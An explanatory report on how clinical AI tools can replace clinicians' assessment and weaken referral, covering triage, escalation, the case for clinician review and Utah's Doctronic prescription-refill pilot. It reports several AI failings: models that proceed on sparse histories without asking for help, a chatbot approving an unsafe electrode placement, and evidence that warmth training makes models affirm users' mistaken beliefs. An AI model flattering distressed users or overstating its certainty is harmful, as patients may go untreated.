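# Clinical AI tools that replace assessment and weaken referral to human clinicians

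## What clinical assessment is and how a tool can come to replace it

Clinical AI tools are programs that do part of the work of medical care, such as writing up consultations, sorting patients by urgency, or answering patients' questions about their health. Many newer ones run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce fluent writing on almost any subject. Hospitals and general practices adopt clinical AI tools largely to save staff time. Members of the public also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT at home, with no health service involved.

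Any of these tools can help a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional who looks after patients), but it can also end up replacing the clinician's judgement. A patient who needs a clinician may then never reach one, or may reach one who no longer examines the case. People disagree about how much of that judgement a health service can safely hand over, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what clinicians do when they assess a patient.

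### What a clinician does in an assessment

Assessment means gathering and weighing a patient's history, examination findings and test results to decide what is wrong, how urgent it is and what to do. The US National Academies report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes the diagnostic part of this work as a cycle. The clinician collects information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis (often a list of candidates) and collects more, judging throughout whether the information is sufficient. The information comes from talking to and examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues, in whatever order suits the case.

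A clinician needs enough confidence to choose the next step well, not certainty. How much confidence is enough depends on the harm that treatment, further tests or waiting might do. For example, doctors test for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, on fairly slight suspicion, because the benefit of prompt treatment can far outweigh the harm of unnecessary treatment.

Clinicians get a good deal of their information from the patient's body rather than from words. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), a manual for nurses who receive patients at US emergency departments, recommends looking, listening and touching as the quickest way to check whether a patient is stable. The nurse may need only to note how hard the patient is working to breathe, the quality of the pulse, and the colour, warmth and dampness of the skin. A doctor who has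 met the patient before can also compare today's posture and complexion with last month's.

Remote care gradually removes some of this information. One patient interviewed for *What items should be included in an early warning score*, a study of remote care for suspected COVID-19, remembered clinicians counting breaths by watching the patient's chest over a video link. A clinician on the telephone can't see the patient but can still hear when a caller is unable to finish a sentence, one of the signs behind the *TeLePhone Respiratory (TeLePoR) score to assess the risk of immediate respiratory support*. In a typed exchange, the clinician can't hear the patient either. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* acknowledges that its two groups were not doing interchangeable tasks, because the clinicians had sound and picture while the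 models had only transcripts. A patient can still type in a measurement if they own the device and know to report the number.

Assessment also involves finding facts that nobody has mentioned. Štajduhar (2026), in *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, points out that a model can arrange a long hospital record into a coherent history even when the record omits a symptom or still lists a medicine that the patient has stopped taking. A clinician who senses that the history does not fit can ask about it. Many chatbots also ask questions, but only a question about the missing fact will bring it out. An older patient having a heart attack, for example, may complain of tiredness and confusion and not think to mention any chest symptoms.

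Assessment also continues over time. Many illnesses look alike on the first day, so general practitioners (GPs) often wait a few days to see whether symptoms worsen or fade, a technique they call the test of time. A patient's response to treatment is further evidence about the diagnosis, though not proof, since some patients would have recovered anyway and others do not respond even when the diagnosis is right.

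### Triage, escalation and safety-netting

*Emergency Department Triage* (2025), a handbook from the American College of Emergency Physicians and the Emergency Nurses Association, defines triage as a rapid evaluation of how acutely ill patients are, which determines the order or place in which clinicians see them. Under the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level scale the handbook teaches, a nurse first asks whether the patient needs lifesaving treatment at once (level 1) and then whether the situation is high-risk (level 2). Other patients get level 3, 4 or 5, depending on how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests or scans, the nurse expects them to need. Abnormal vital signs or worsening in the waiting room can move a patient to a more urgent level.

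Under-triage means giving a case less urgency than it needs, and over-triage means giving it more. In an emergency department, triage comes before a fuller assessment and does not replace it. But triage by telephone or online form may end with advice to stay at home, and then it is the only assessment the patient gets.

Escalation means passing a case to a person with more skill or authority in time for that person to act. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* divides escalation on hospital wards into two parts. Staff recognise that a patient is getting worse and communicate it, and then someone manages the deterioration. Recognition requires judgement as well as spotting abnormal numbers. *Learning Out of Hours*, a review of junior doctors' training on nights and weekends, treats knowing that a case exceeds one's competence and seeking help as clinical judgement.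 A tool that decides when to call a human is therefore making a clinical decision.

When a clinician sends a patient home in some doubt, safety-netting means telling the patient which changes should bring them back. The GP Roger Neighbour introduced the term in 1987, according to *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022). He had doctors ask themselves what they expected to happen if they were right, how they would find out if they were wrong, and what they would do then. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* distinguishes safety-netting, which has the conditional form "if x happens then do y", from ordinary follow-up such as "come back on Tuesday". Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend that the clinician explain the uncertainty, name the worrying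 signs and the time frame, and make sure that the patient understands and agrees. They do not regard a leaflet as a substitute for this conversation.

### The three kinds of tool

Documentation tools write the clinical record. The best known is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Suppose a GP sees a man with a painful knee. The scribe drafts the note while she bends the joint and feels for fluid. She then reads the draft, changes "left knee" to "right knee", adds the findings she didn't say aloud, and signs. Her signature is the sign-off, a clinician's formal approval of an AI draft or recommendation.

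Triage tools collect symptoms and sort patients. *Exploring an AI-First Healthcare System* (Gates, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes intake software that combines health records, patients' messages and home monitor readings to estimate risk and route people before a clinician speaks to them. For example, a woman fills in her practice's online form about pain on passing urine. The software asks about fever and back pain and puts her in the same-day queue. A nurse notices from her record that she is pregnant, moves her up the queue and phones her.

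Patient education tools explain medical information to patients. Štajduhar remarks that doctors have to fit a proper explanation in among everything else in their working day. A doctor with ten minutes to tell a man that he has type 2 diabetes can have a language model draft a page in plain words. The doctor can then check the page against the man's prescriptions and give it to him with the clinic's telephone number at the bottom.

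In all three cases a clinician has assessed the patient or is about to, and the tool saves some of the labour around it.

### Three routes to substitution

Substitution occurs when a tool's output takes the place of an assessment that a clinician would otherwise have made, whether or not anyone decided that it should. If a person had no doctor to go to, a chatbot's answer has not replaced an assessment, whether the answer is good or bad.

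One way a tool can replace assessment is by taking the clinician out of the pathway. This is usually a deliberate choice, which a health service can announce, cost and test. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, mention a programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill prescriptions. Where refill requests used to go to a doctor, the doctor had a chance, perhaps seldom used, to ask whether the medicine still suited the patient.

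A tool can also replace assessment when the clinician stays but approves its output without assessing the patient. The nurse with the Monday queue accepts the software's order for all eighty forms, and the GP signs the knee note without reading it. The reasons include lack of time and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Approval without assessment is hard to detect from outside. Poursoltan and colleagues note that when a reviewer changes very little, the draft may have been accurate or the scrutiny may have been poor.

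Finally, a tool can replace assessment when a patient gets an answer from a chatbot and does not book an appointment. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* opens with a hopeful version, in which people carry out preliminary health assessments and manage chronic conditions without immediate help from a clinician. Often the visit would have been unnecessary and the patient loses nothing. When it was necessary, the health service may have no record of the case because the visit never took place.

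### Levels of human involvement

Developers and hospitals usually describe a tool's safeguards by the role a person plays. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the tool acts first, and a person monitors its outputs and can step in. In automated operation, the tool does the task by itself. Poursoltan and colleagues add that automated systems still need established rules for passing difficult cases to staff, and people to handle them.

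PHTI, the Peterson Health Technology Institute in the United States, works through one example, the adjustment of blood pressure drugs, on a scale of its own with four levels:

| PHTI's level | What happens | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | A device shows the readings; the clinician decides on any change | Human in the loop |
| Semi-autonomous | AI recommends a change; the clinician must approve it | Human in the loop |
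| Supervised autonomy | AI instructs the patient to change the dose; clinicians intervene if a safety threshold is crossed | Human on the loop |
| Full autonomy | AI starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight | Automated |

The last row is only a loose match, because PHTI's full autonomy involves no clinician oversight, while automation, as Poursoltan and colleagues use the term, keeps some. PHTI calls full autonomy hypothetical and knows of no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration that works without oversight.

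These terms specify who can intervene and when, but not what that person does with the opportunity. A doctor who approves every dose change without looking at the patient's readings is still in the loop, even though the tool has replaced the doctor's assessment. The terms also do not cover a patient who relies on a chatbot's answer and stays at home, because "human" in Poursoltan and colleagues' scheme means health system staff.

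### The escalation path

When a patient in danger starts with a tool, five things have to happen before help arrives:

1. The tool recognises the danger.
2. The tool advises care.
3. The patient acts on the advice.
4. The patient reaches a clinician.
5. The clinician reassesses the patient.

*In-hospital cardiac arrest* (Smith, 2010) proposed a "chain of prevention" for patients who deteriorate on a ward. Its five steps are staff education, monitoring, recognition, the call for help and the response. Ward patients have staff around them, but someone using an AI tool at home has to recognise their own deterioration alone, while ill.

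Ruth, an invented patient, is 38 and has asthma. It is Friday evening, the third day of a cold, and she has been using her inhaler since morning. She is in early respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. She cannot finish a sentence in one breath, which NHS Scotland's *Recognition of acute asthma* lists as a sign of a severe attack. She is also exhausted and her wheeze has gone. In a severe attack, exhaustion and a silent chest are signs that her life is at risk. A blood test could also mislead, because her carbon dioxide might be "normal". That too is on the list of danger signs, because someone breathing so hard should have a level below normal.

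Ruth opens the chatbot on her practice's website and types that the cough is bad, the wheezing has stopped and she is just very tired. Typing takes no breath, so she can write complete sentences however breathless she is. The tool classes her message as a cold that is getting better. But Patient.info's *Acute severe asthma and status asthmaticus* warns that a very tight chest may not wheeze at all, because too little air is moving. Ruth would have gone to hospital if told to, and a doctor there was free to see her, but nothing prompted her to go.

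Suppose instead that the tool has her try to read a sentence aloud and flags severe asthma when she cannot. The second step can still fail if the reply gives six paragraphs on inhaler technique and ends by suggesting she see a doctor if symptoms persist. Under NHS Scotland's standard for first contacts, including receptionists and call takers, such a patient gets immediate access to a professional trained in the emergency treatment of asthma.

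Suppose instead that the tool clearly tells Ruth to call an ambulance now. She has two children asleep upstairs, and last winter she waited six hours in an emergency department and came home with the same inhaler, so she decides to see how she is in the morning. The tool's log shows a correct recommendation, but Friedemann Smith and colleagues list earlier experiences of health care and personal circumstances among the things a clinician should consider when giving such advice.

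Suppose instead that she acts at once and presses the button marked "contact a clinician". The tool has recognised the problem and given sound advice, and she has followed it, but her message goes to an inbox that the practice won't open until Monday.

Finally, suppose Ruth reaches an out-of-hours clinic, where a doctor sees her within the hour. The tool has already sent a summary that correctly identifies acute asthma, with a draft plan for steroid tablets and a review in two days. NHS Scotland's *Management of acute asthma in adults in general practice* sets out what a reassessment would involve. The doctor would measure her peak flow (how fast she can blow air out), oxygen level, breathing rate and pulse, check whether she can complete a sentence, and listen to her chest. Her chest would be silent, a sign that the attack is life-threatening, and the doctor would start treatment and send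 her to hospital at once. But this doctor has a full waiting room, finds the summary sensible and signs the plan, so Ruth goes home without anyone having measured her oxygen level.

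## The case for keeping a clinician's own assessment in every pathway

Several professional bodies and safety researchers worry about failures like the one that sent Ruth home, and they want clinicians to keep assessing patients themselves, even when software has already assessed them.

Nurses' organisations hold this view most firmly. *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022) sets out the ethics position of the American Nurses Association (ANA), the main professional body for registered nurses in the United States. It quotes the ANA's code of ethics, which describes technologies as "adjunct to, not replacements for, the nurse's knowledge and skill". In April 2026 the ANA brought nursing leaders together to agree a position on AI. The ANA's *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing. Nurses must shape what comes next* states that "AI must support, not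 replace, professional nursing judgment." *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that participants wanted nurses to have final authority in all care decisions. The American Academy of Nursing's position statement of February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, backs AI that will "support, rather than supplant" nurses' judgement, and asks that every organisation's AI policy require a human in the loop.

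In January 2026, ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates safety incidents and tests medical devices, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its yearly list of health technology hazards, ahead of sudden computer outages and counterfeit medical products. In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, argues that "the algorithms cannot replace the expertise, education, and experience of medical professionals". ECRI's staff had asked one chatbot whether a surgical team could place a return electrode, the pad that carries current safely out of the body during electrosurgery, over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which could burn the patient.

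ECRI ranks hazards by expert judgement rather than by counting injuries. Advisory Board's *The 10 biggest health technology hazards, according to ECRI* (2026) reports that ECRI's engineers, scientists and clinicians nominate hazards from their own expertise, though ECRI also draws on incident reports and its own testing. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* (2026) adds that ECRI tested only general chatbots, not those designed for health. The ranking is therefore a good reason to distrust a general chatbot on a medical question, but weak evidence about a triage system that a hospital has tested on its own patients.

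In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, an article for the health news site STAT, Goodman and Morgan (2026) worry mainly about whether software will call a human when it has to. They write that AI does well in medical exams but is "much worse at knowing when to ask for help or admit uncertainty". They compare a doctor who is on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a pupil turns up at the office.

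These groups do not all ask for the same thing. Goodman and Morgan want more research, not a clinician in every pathway. A nurse could exercise "final authority" just by clicking a button. Four arguments support the fullest version of the view, which requires a clinician to gather and weigh evidence about each patient before a decision takes effect.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
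| Facts nobody volunteered | Patients leave out decisive facts because they don't know which facts matter. A clinician can question and examine them; a tool may work only from what they typed. | Someone able to question and examine should assess every patient. |
| Lopsided costs | Missing a dangerous illness does far more harm than an unnecessary referral. An incomplete history leaves the dangerous illness possible. | The less a tool knows about a patient, the more readily it should refer. |
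| Skill and vigilance | Clinicians keep their judgement sharp by using it. Approving a tool's output gives them little practice. | Clinicians should go on assessing patients themselves. |
| Duty of care | Someone must answer for each decision about a patient. Only a licensed person can do so. | A licensed person should make the decision. |

### Facts that nobody volunteered

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, or that it began as she lifted a suitcase. Any of these details would make a doctor think of subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The tool doesn't ask about them, suggests tension headache or migraine, and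 assigns her to routine follow-up. It mentions a haemorrhage only when prompted. The tool did not misread anything she typed. In one set of simulated headache cases that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, models of the same class find the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time when given a complete history.

The argument also covers physical findings. The American Academy of Nursing considers touch, observation and non-verbal communication essential to nursing assessment, and it wants researchers to study ambient listening systems that require nurses to say their observations aloud. Rossetti (2026) quotes a nurse in a national study who welcomed AI but wanted room for clinical judgement "because you're at the bedside, you're laying eyes on the patient".

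The best objection is that software can also ask questions and clinicians also miss things. Sivanathan and colleagues cite evidence against their own position from a randomised study of 13,917 people, in which AI agents conducted a systematic symptom interview before settling on a diagnosis. The agents' lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians working from the same dialogue. However, those clinicians had not conducted the interview themselves and could not examine anyone. Prompting models to gather more history doesn't reliably help either, and in another experiment it lowered their diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

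Sivanathan and colleagues also discuss a comparison on real emergency department cases, in which an OpenAI model outperformed attending physicians at every diagnostic stage. They object that clinicians had written the notes the model worked from, and that the model did not include significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses than the physicians did. The first objection is a good one, but the second supports neither side, because the physicians showed no clear advantage on those diagnoses either. The case for a clinician's own assessment is therefore strongest for physical findings such as Ruth's silent chest, and weaker for facts that a well-designed set of questions could bring out.

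### Lopsided costs

Sivanathan and colleagues put the harm of missing a subarachnoid haemorrhage orders of magnitude above the harm of an unnecessary scan. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that 1,000 people each type that they have a new headache, that 10 of them have a haemorrhage, and that a missed haemorrhage does 200 times as much harm as a needless hospital visit. If *p* is the chance that a given person has a haemorrhage, sending that person to hospital does more good than harm when

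200 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

This holds whenever *p* is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. On the first message alone, everyone's chance is 1%, so everyone should go.

Suppose the tool asks whether the pain came on suddenly, and 9 of the 10 people with a haemorrhage say yes, as do 99 of the other 990. Those who say yes have a 9 in 108 (about 8%) chance of a haemorrhage and should go to hospital. Those who say no have a 1 in 892 (about 0.1%) chance, which is low enough to send them home with safety-netting advice. A tool that never asks, and treats everyone as if they had answered no, sends all 1,000 home and misses all 10 haemorrhages.

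Counting a needless visit as one unit of harm, the three policies compare like this:

| Policy | Needless visits | Missed haemorrhages | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone home | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Send everyone to hospital | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Ask, then send those who say yes | 99 | 1 | 299 |

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a clinician who has only a sparse history as lowering the threshold for investigation. In this example the threshold stays at 0.5%, and the patient stays above it because the question is unanswered. Either way, the practical advice is to ask the question, and to refer the patient if it can't be asked.

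Over-referral also causes harm. Sivanathan and colleagues list crowded emergency departments, chains of further tests, and staff who stop responding to alarms, so they would not accept a tool that handled all uncertainty by referring everyone. A second difficulty is that the argument establishes when to refer but not who must decide. A program that asked the right question and applied the 0.5% threshold would satisfy it. The argument therefore supports keeping a clinician in every pathway only if present tools do not behave like this.

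### Likely answers and safe ones

Sivanathan and colleagues make that claim about large language models, and trace the problem to training. A model first learns to predict the words most likely to come next in a text. Developers then adjust it towards answers that people prefer and find helpful. Neither stage accounts for the fact that a missed haemorrhage does far more harm than a needless scan. Most headaches are harmless, so a model that gives the likely answer will usually be right. In the example above, a program that told all 1,000 people they had no haemorrhage would be correct 99% of the time, but it would be useless for triage because it would miss every haemorrhage.

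Patients often arrive with an explanation, such as stress, or an apology for wasting someone's time. A triage nurse should not be reassured by either until she has ruled out the dangerous possibilities. The second stage may make a model worse at this. Sivanathan and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user is distressed.

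Training a model to produce likely text does not necessarily make it favour likely diagnoses. Medical textbooks follow descriptions of sudden severe headache with warnings about bleeding, so a model trained on them can give the same warning. Goodman and Morgan point out that developers can also train models to be cautious, but doubt that companies have much incentive to do so without regulation. A model's training is a reason to suspect that it favours likely diagnoses, but only its behaviour can confirm this.

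In 1,000 simulated headache consultations, a model recognised that it could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when it had complete histories and 13.8% when only 20% of the information remained. Sivanathan and colleagues say the rate "barely moved", which understates a more than twofold rise, but the model still went ahead in about six out of seven of the sparsest cases. Its list of possible diagnoses did not widen. The researchers cite no figure for doctors given the same sparse histories, so the test shows a dangerous tendency in models but not that clinicians lack it.

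Their conclusion is also narrower than the view it supports. They object to software that triages new patients with little or no clinician involvement, but explicitly do not object to tools that assist clinicians. Eight of the thirteen authors list the firm Atman Labs as an affiliation, and the paper declares no conflict of interest.

### Skill and vigilance

The American Nurses Association (2026) lists the erosion of professional judgement through overreliance on AI among the significant risks identified at its April meeting. Meadowlands Media's *ANA Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on AI in Healthcare* quotes a warning from the meeting summary that poorly designed tools may reduce nurses' ability to "see the whole patient, question outputs and exercise professional reasoning". ECRI's *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns 2026* (2026) ranks AI first, partly because unchecked dependence on it can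 erode critical thinking.

Relying on software for ordinary cases could plausibly make clinicians worse at spotting unusual ones. A nurse who has seen hundreds of ordinary chest infections can more easily notice an odd one. If software handles the ordinary ones, she sees fewer of them, and she may also stop looking hard at cases that software has already labelled. Goodman and Morgan foresee AI scribes offering diagnoses based on conversations that clinicians do not closely remember. These are experts' fears, though, and the evidence on lost skill is better considered alongside the question of what a clinician's sign-off is worth.

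Even if the fears are right, addressing them doesn't require a clinician to assess every patient. A service could keep its nurses in practice by having them regularly assess some patients without seeing the tool's output. The American Academy of Nursing itself expects chatbots to take over routine tasks and free nurses for complex care, which might give nurses more practice with difficult patients.

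The argument also raises doubts about the safeguard the academy recommends, because a human in the loop may only approve outputs. People who fear lost vigilance should ask that the clinician form a view before seeing the tool's answer, which takes more time and saves less money.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

Under the ANA's code of ethics, as Stokes quotes it, nurses remain accountable for their practice even when a system or technology fails. Unlike software, a nurse has a licence that she can lose over a bad decision. Patricia Ball Dunlap, a doctoral candidate quoted by the University of Minnesota, says that a nurse who cannot understand why an algorithm flagged a patient may struggle to meet her duty to advocate for that patient. Attendees at the ANA's April meeting went further and regarded opaque systems as incompatible with professional accountability.

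Lawmakers could change the rules on who or what can hold a licence. The American Academy of Nursing describes a proposal for "digital boards" that would license, oversee and discipline AI much as state boards do clinicians. Utah's refill pilot with the company Doctronic is a small step in that direction. Oregon, by contrast, bars non-human entities from using nursing titles.

A more awkward reply, which holds even if the law never changes, is that making a nurse answerable does not make her examine the patient. She may only take the blame for an output that she had neither the time nor the information to question. Pennic reports that this danger was recognised at the ANA's meeting, as the split of liability between nurse, institution and developer remains unclear and nurses fear for their licences. The duty-of-care argument therefore supports a clinician's decision only where the employer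 also gives the clinician the means to make one. Without those means, it is a better argument for holding the employer or the developer responsible.

### Patients who have no clinician

All four arguments compare a tool with an available clinician, which many patients don't have. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access, and surge in preventable* ranks reduced access to rural health care second among its patient-safety concerns, behind AI in diagnosis. Medical Economics (2026) quotes an estimate that about 60% of US rural hospitals no longer provide obstetric care. In a Sacred Heart University survey cited in TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026), 38% of respondents faced long waits for appointments and 24% found it hard to book one.

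For a patient two hours from the nearest clinic, the tool should be compared with a web search, a relative's opinion or no advice at all. A tool that misses one haemorrhage in ten may still help such a patient a great deal. Goodman and Morgan accept much of this. They call access to care in the United States abysmal, and are cautiously enthusiastic about cheap advice and easier refills.

People who want a clinician in every pathway can answer that the shortage of clinicians is partly a choice. ECRI expects closures and rising costs to push more patients towards chatbots as a substitute for professional advice. If a health service closes a clinic because a chatbot is available, the chatbot replaces a clinician's assessment for all of that clinic's patients. The shortage is a good reason to offer tools to people who have no other care, but not to withdraw clinicians from people who have them.

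### What "support, not replace" leaves open

Nearly everyone who wants to keep a clinician's own assessment in every pathway says, in some form, that AI should support clinicians. According to the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026), ECRI also describes AI as a tool to "supplement and support clinical expertise". But almost any deployment can be said to fit that description.

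Two hypothetical clinics buy the same triage software. In one, a nurse phones each patient and judges the urgency herself before comparing her view with the software's. In the other, a nurse approves eighty cases in ten minutes. Both managers can truthfully say that the software supports the nurse and that she has the final authority, even though the second clinic has replaced her assessment. The principle they cite doesn't require the second manager to measure anything, and it doesn't specify any result that would count as a breach.

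A defender could say that a professional code states values and leaves measurement to others. The association plans more detailed guidance, including nurse-led guardrails and a practical playbook. The American Academy of Nursing comes closer to a test. It wants organisations to assess the effect on workflow before they deploy AI that could change how nurses and patients interact, and to prioritise preserving the full scope of nursing assessment. A hospital could fail such a review if someone set a limit on how much assessment could be lost, but the academy doesn't set one.

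### What would change the holders' minds

Sivanathan and colleagues make the most specific proposal. They want developers to test software on simulated patients designed to withhold information before anyone lets it triage new patients alone. The tests should systematically vary how much is withheld, and only the evaluators should know the true diagnosis. The scoring should penalise both missed dangerous conditions, according to the harm they cause, and needless escalation. It should be based on what the software does, not on how it explains its reasoning.

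Sivanathan and colleagues would also make developers prove that the simulation is realistic. Clinicians should be unable to tell its transcripts from real ones, rare dangerous illnesses should appear as often and in as many forms as in real life, and good results in the simulation should predict good results with real patients. Until developers have shown the last two, a high score would meet one requirement for deployment but would not be enough to permit it. Sivanathan and colleagues name no pass mark, so a developer and a critic could still disagree over the same results.

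Goodman and Morgan ask for small controlled studies of how clinicians respond to AI hand-offs, followed by large trials that track doctors' real decisions and patients' outcomes. Independent researchers would need data that companies now hold. Good enough results could persuade Goodman and Morgan, judging by their comparison with Waymo, the driverless car company, which they describe as probably safer overall but short of public trust.

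It is harder to say what would persuade the nursing bodies. The academy's thirteen recommendations include research and evaluation, but neither they nor the ethics statement of the American Nurses Association (ANA) specifies a finding that would justify removing the human from the loop. Part of their case concerns what care is. The ANA holds that AI cannot replace human connection or ethical responsibility, and accuracy scores don't measure either. If a large trial found that patients did as well when software alone decided who needed a nurse, the ANA could accept the result and still object that nobody had taken responsibility for the decision.

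## The case for letting AI handle routine care and refer the exceptions

Officials in Utah, and the companies whose products they are testing, think software can decide routine cases by itself if it passes the unusual ones to a clinician. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctronic also sells video appointments with doctors. Politico called the pilot the first known US effort to rely solely on AI for renewals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

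Supporters argue that AI should be compared with the care patients get now, which may be a doctor's hurried approval of a refill, a wait of several weeks, or no doctor at all. They also argue that a regulator can grant autonomy in stages, with doctors checking everything at first and checking less as evidence of safety builds up.

### The comparison with existing care

Doctors are supposed to reconsider a drug each time they renew it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a less careful routine, in which a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent blood tests or blood pressure readings. In its proposal to the state, attached to the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic also wrote that clinicians often renew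 prescriptions with no clinical contact with the patient.

Pharmacists sometimes work with even less. Most US states let them dispense an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber, as long as the drug is not a controlled substance (one restricted by law because people may misuse it). In Utah, the refill can be a 30-day supply or the same quantity as last time.

If a clinician would have approved a request without looking at it, software replaces little assessment. A program that asks about side effects, other medicines and new illnesses may examine the case more closely than the clinician would have. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, goes much further and calls the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The pilot could not show that, because it mainly measures how often doctors agree with the software.

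Utah's AI office cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer of the hospital group Intermountain Health, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he was interested in refills both as a public health problem and as a way to use health workers efficiently.

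Patients who run out of a drug can come to harm. The AI office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. But people also forget their medicines or stop taking them because of side effects. In an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. By that figure, easier renewals could prevent at most 37,500 deaths a year (30% of 125,000). The real number must be lower, because his 30% includes people who cannot afford the drug, and a renewal does not make it cheaper.

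The AI office concedes that national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited. It is therefore plausible, but not measured, that clinicians ordinarily hurry through a queue of renewals. The pilot is also open to Utah residents whose own doctors are attentive and easy to reach. It could replace a careless approval for one patient and a careful review for another, so an average across all users might hide harm to the second.

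### How the pilot handles a request

The state and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft". It runs for 12 months, and Doctronic can ask for one extension of up to 12 more.

Walt, an invented patient, is 61 and lives two hours from his doctor. He takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. He creates an account, proves his identity and photographs the label on his pill bottle. The software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for anything more recent. Walt then answers questions about why he takes the drug, whether it is working, any new side effects, symptoms or allergies, what else he takes, and whether he has been ill recently or has overdue blood tests. If his answers fit the guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to his pharmacy.

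The agreement lists 192 drugs that the system may renew, including statins, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The AI office says the list also leaves out injections and short courses of antibiotics. Patients can renew each drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

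The system has to pass a case to a doctor licensed in Utah when:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or raises a safety concern.
- The information about the patient conflicts.
- The patient's condition suggests a complication of the drug.
- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

Doctronic labels each AI-generated renewal so that pharmacists can identify it. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a doctor. The company thus provides a clinician along with the warning, which Ruth's practice did not do on a Friday evening. But if the software cannot confirm a patient's identity or read the medication label earlier in the process, it gives the patient an email address for technical support, even though someone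 who has run out of heart medicine may urgently need a clinician.

The pilot also needed a waiver of state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant one only with the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or under certain telehealth rules, while the company keeps to the agreement. The division also promises not to pursue clinicians merely for being named as the prescriber on the AI's renewals if they have had no direct dealings with the patient. Once doctors stop checking renewals in advance, a prescription can be issued under a doctor's name without any doctor having reviewed it. Patients keep their right to sue, federal law still applies, and either the AI office or Doctronic can end the arrangement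 at any time.

### The three phases

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of performance and outcomes |

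A human is in the loop in phase 1 and on the loop in phases 2 and 3. Hospitals supervise junior doctors in a similar way, closely at first and then less as seniors come to trust them.

Becker's Hospital Review and Medical Economics both reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement sets the total at 250 patients across all classes. Its list has nine classes, so the reported version would require up to nine times as many early reviews. It would also guarantee experience with each class. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots, and 250 patients might include very few who take one.

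The number matters because dangerous renewals are presumably rare. When reviewers find none among *n* patients, statisticians put the highest rate that is still plausible (with 95% confidence) at roughly 3/*n*:

- After 250 patients: 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%
- After 1,250 patients: 3 ÷ 1,250 = 0.24%

So even if the first phase found no errors, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be about one in 83. If only ten of those 250 patients took a blood thinner, the rate for patients on blood thinners could still be about one in four. Phase 1 can reveal that a system is often wrong, but it can't establish that the system is safe with every kind of drug on the list.

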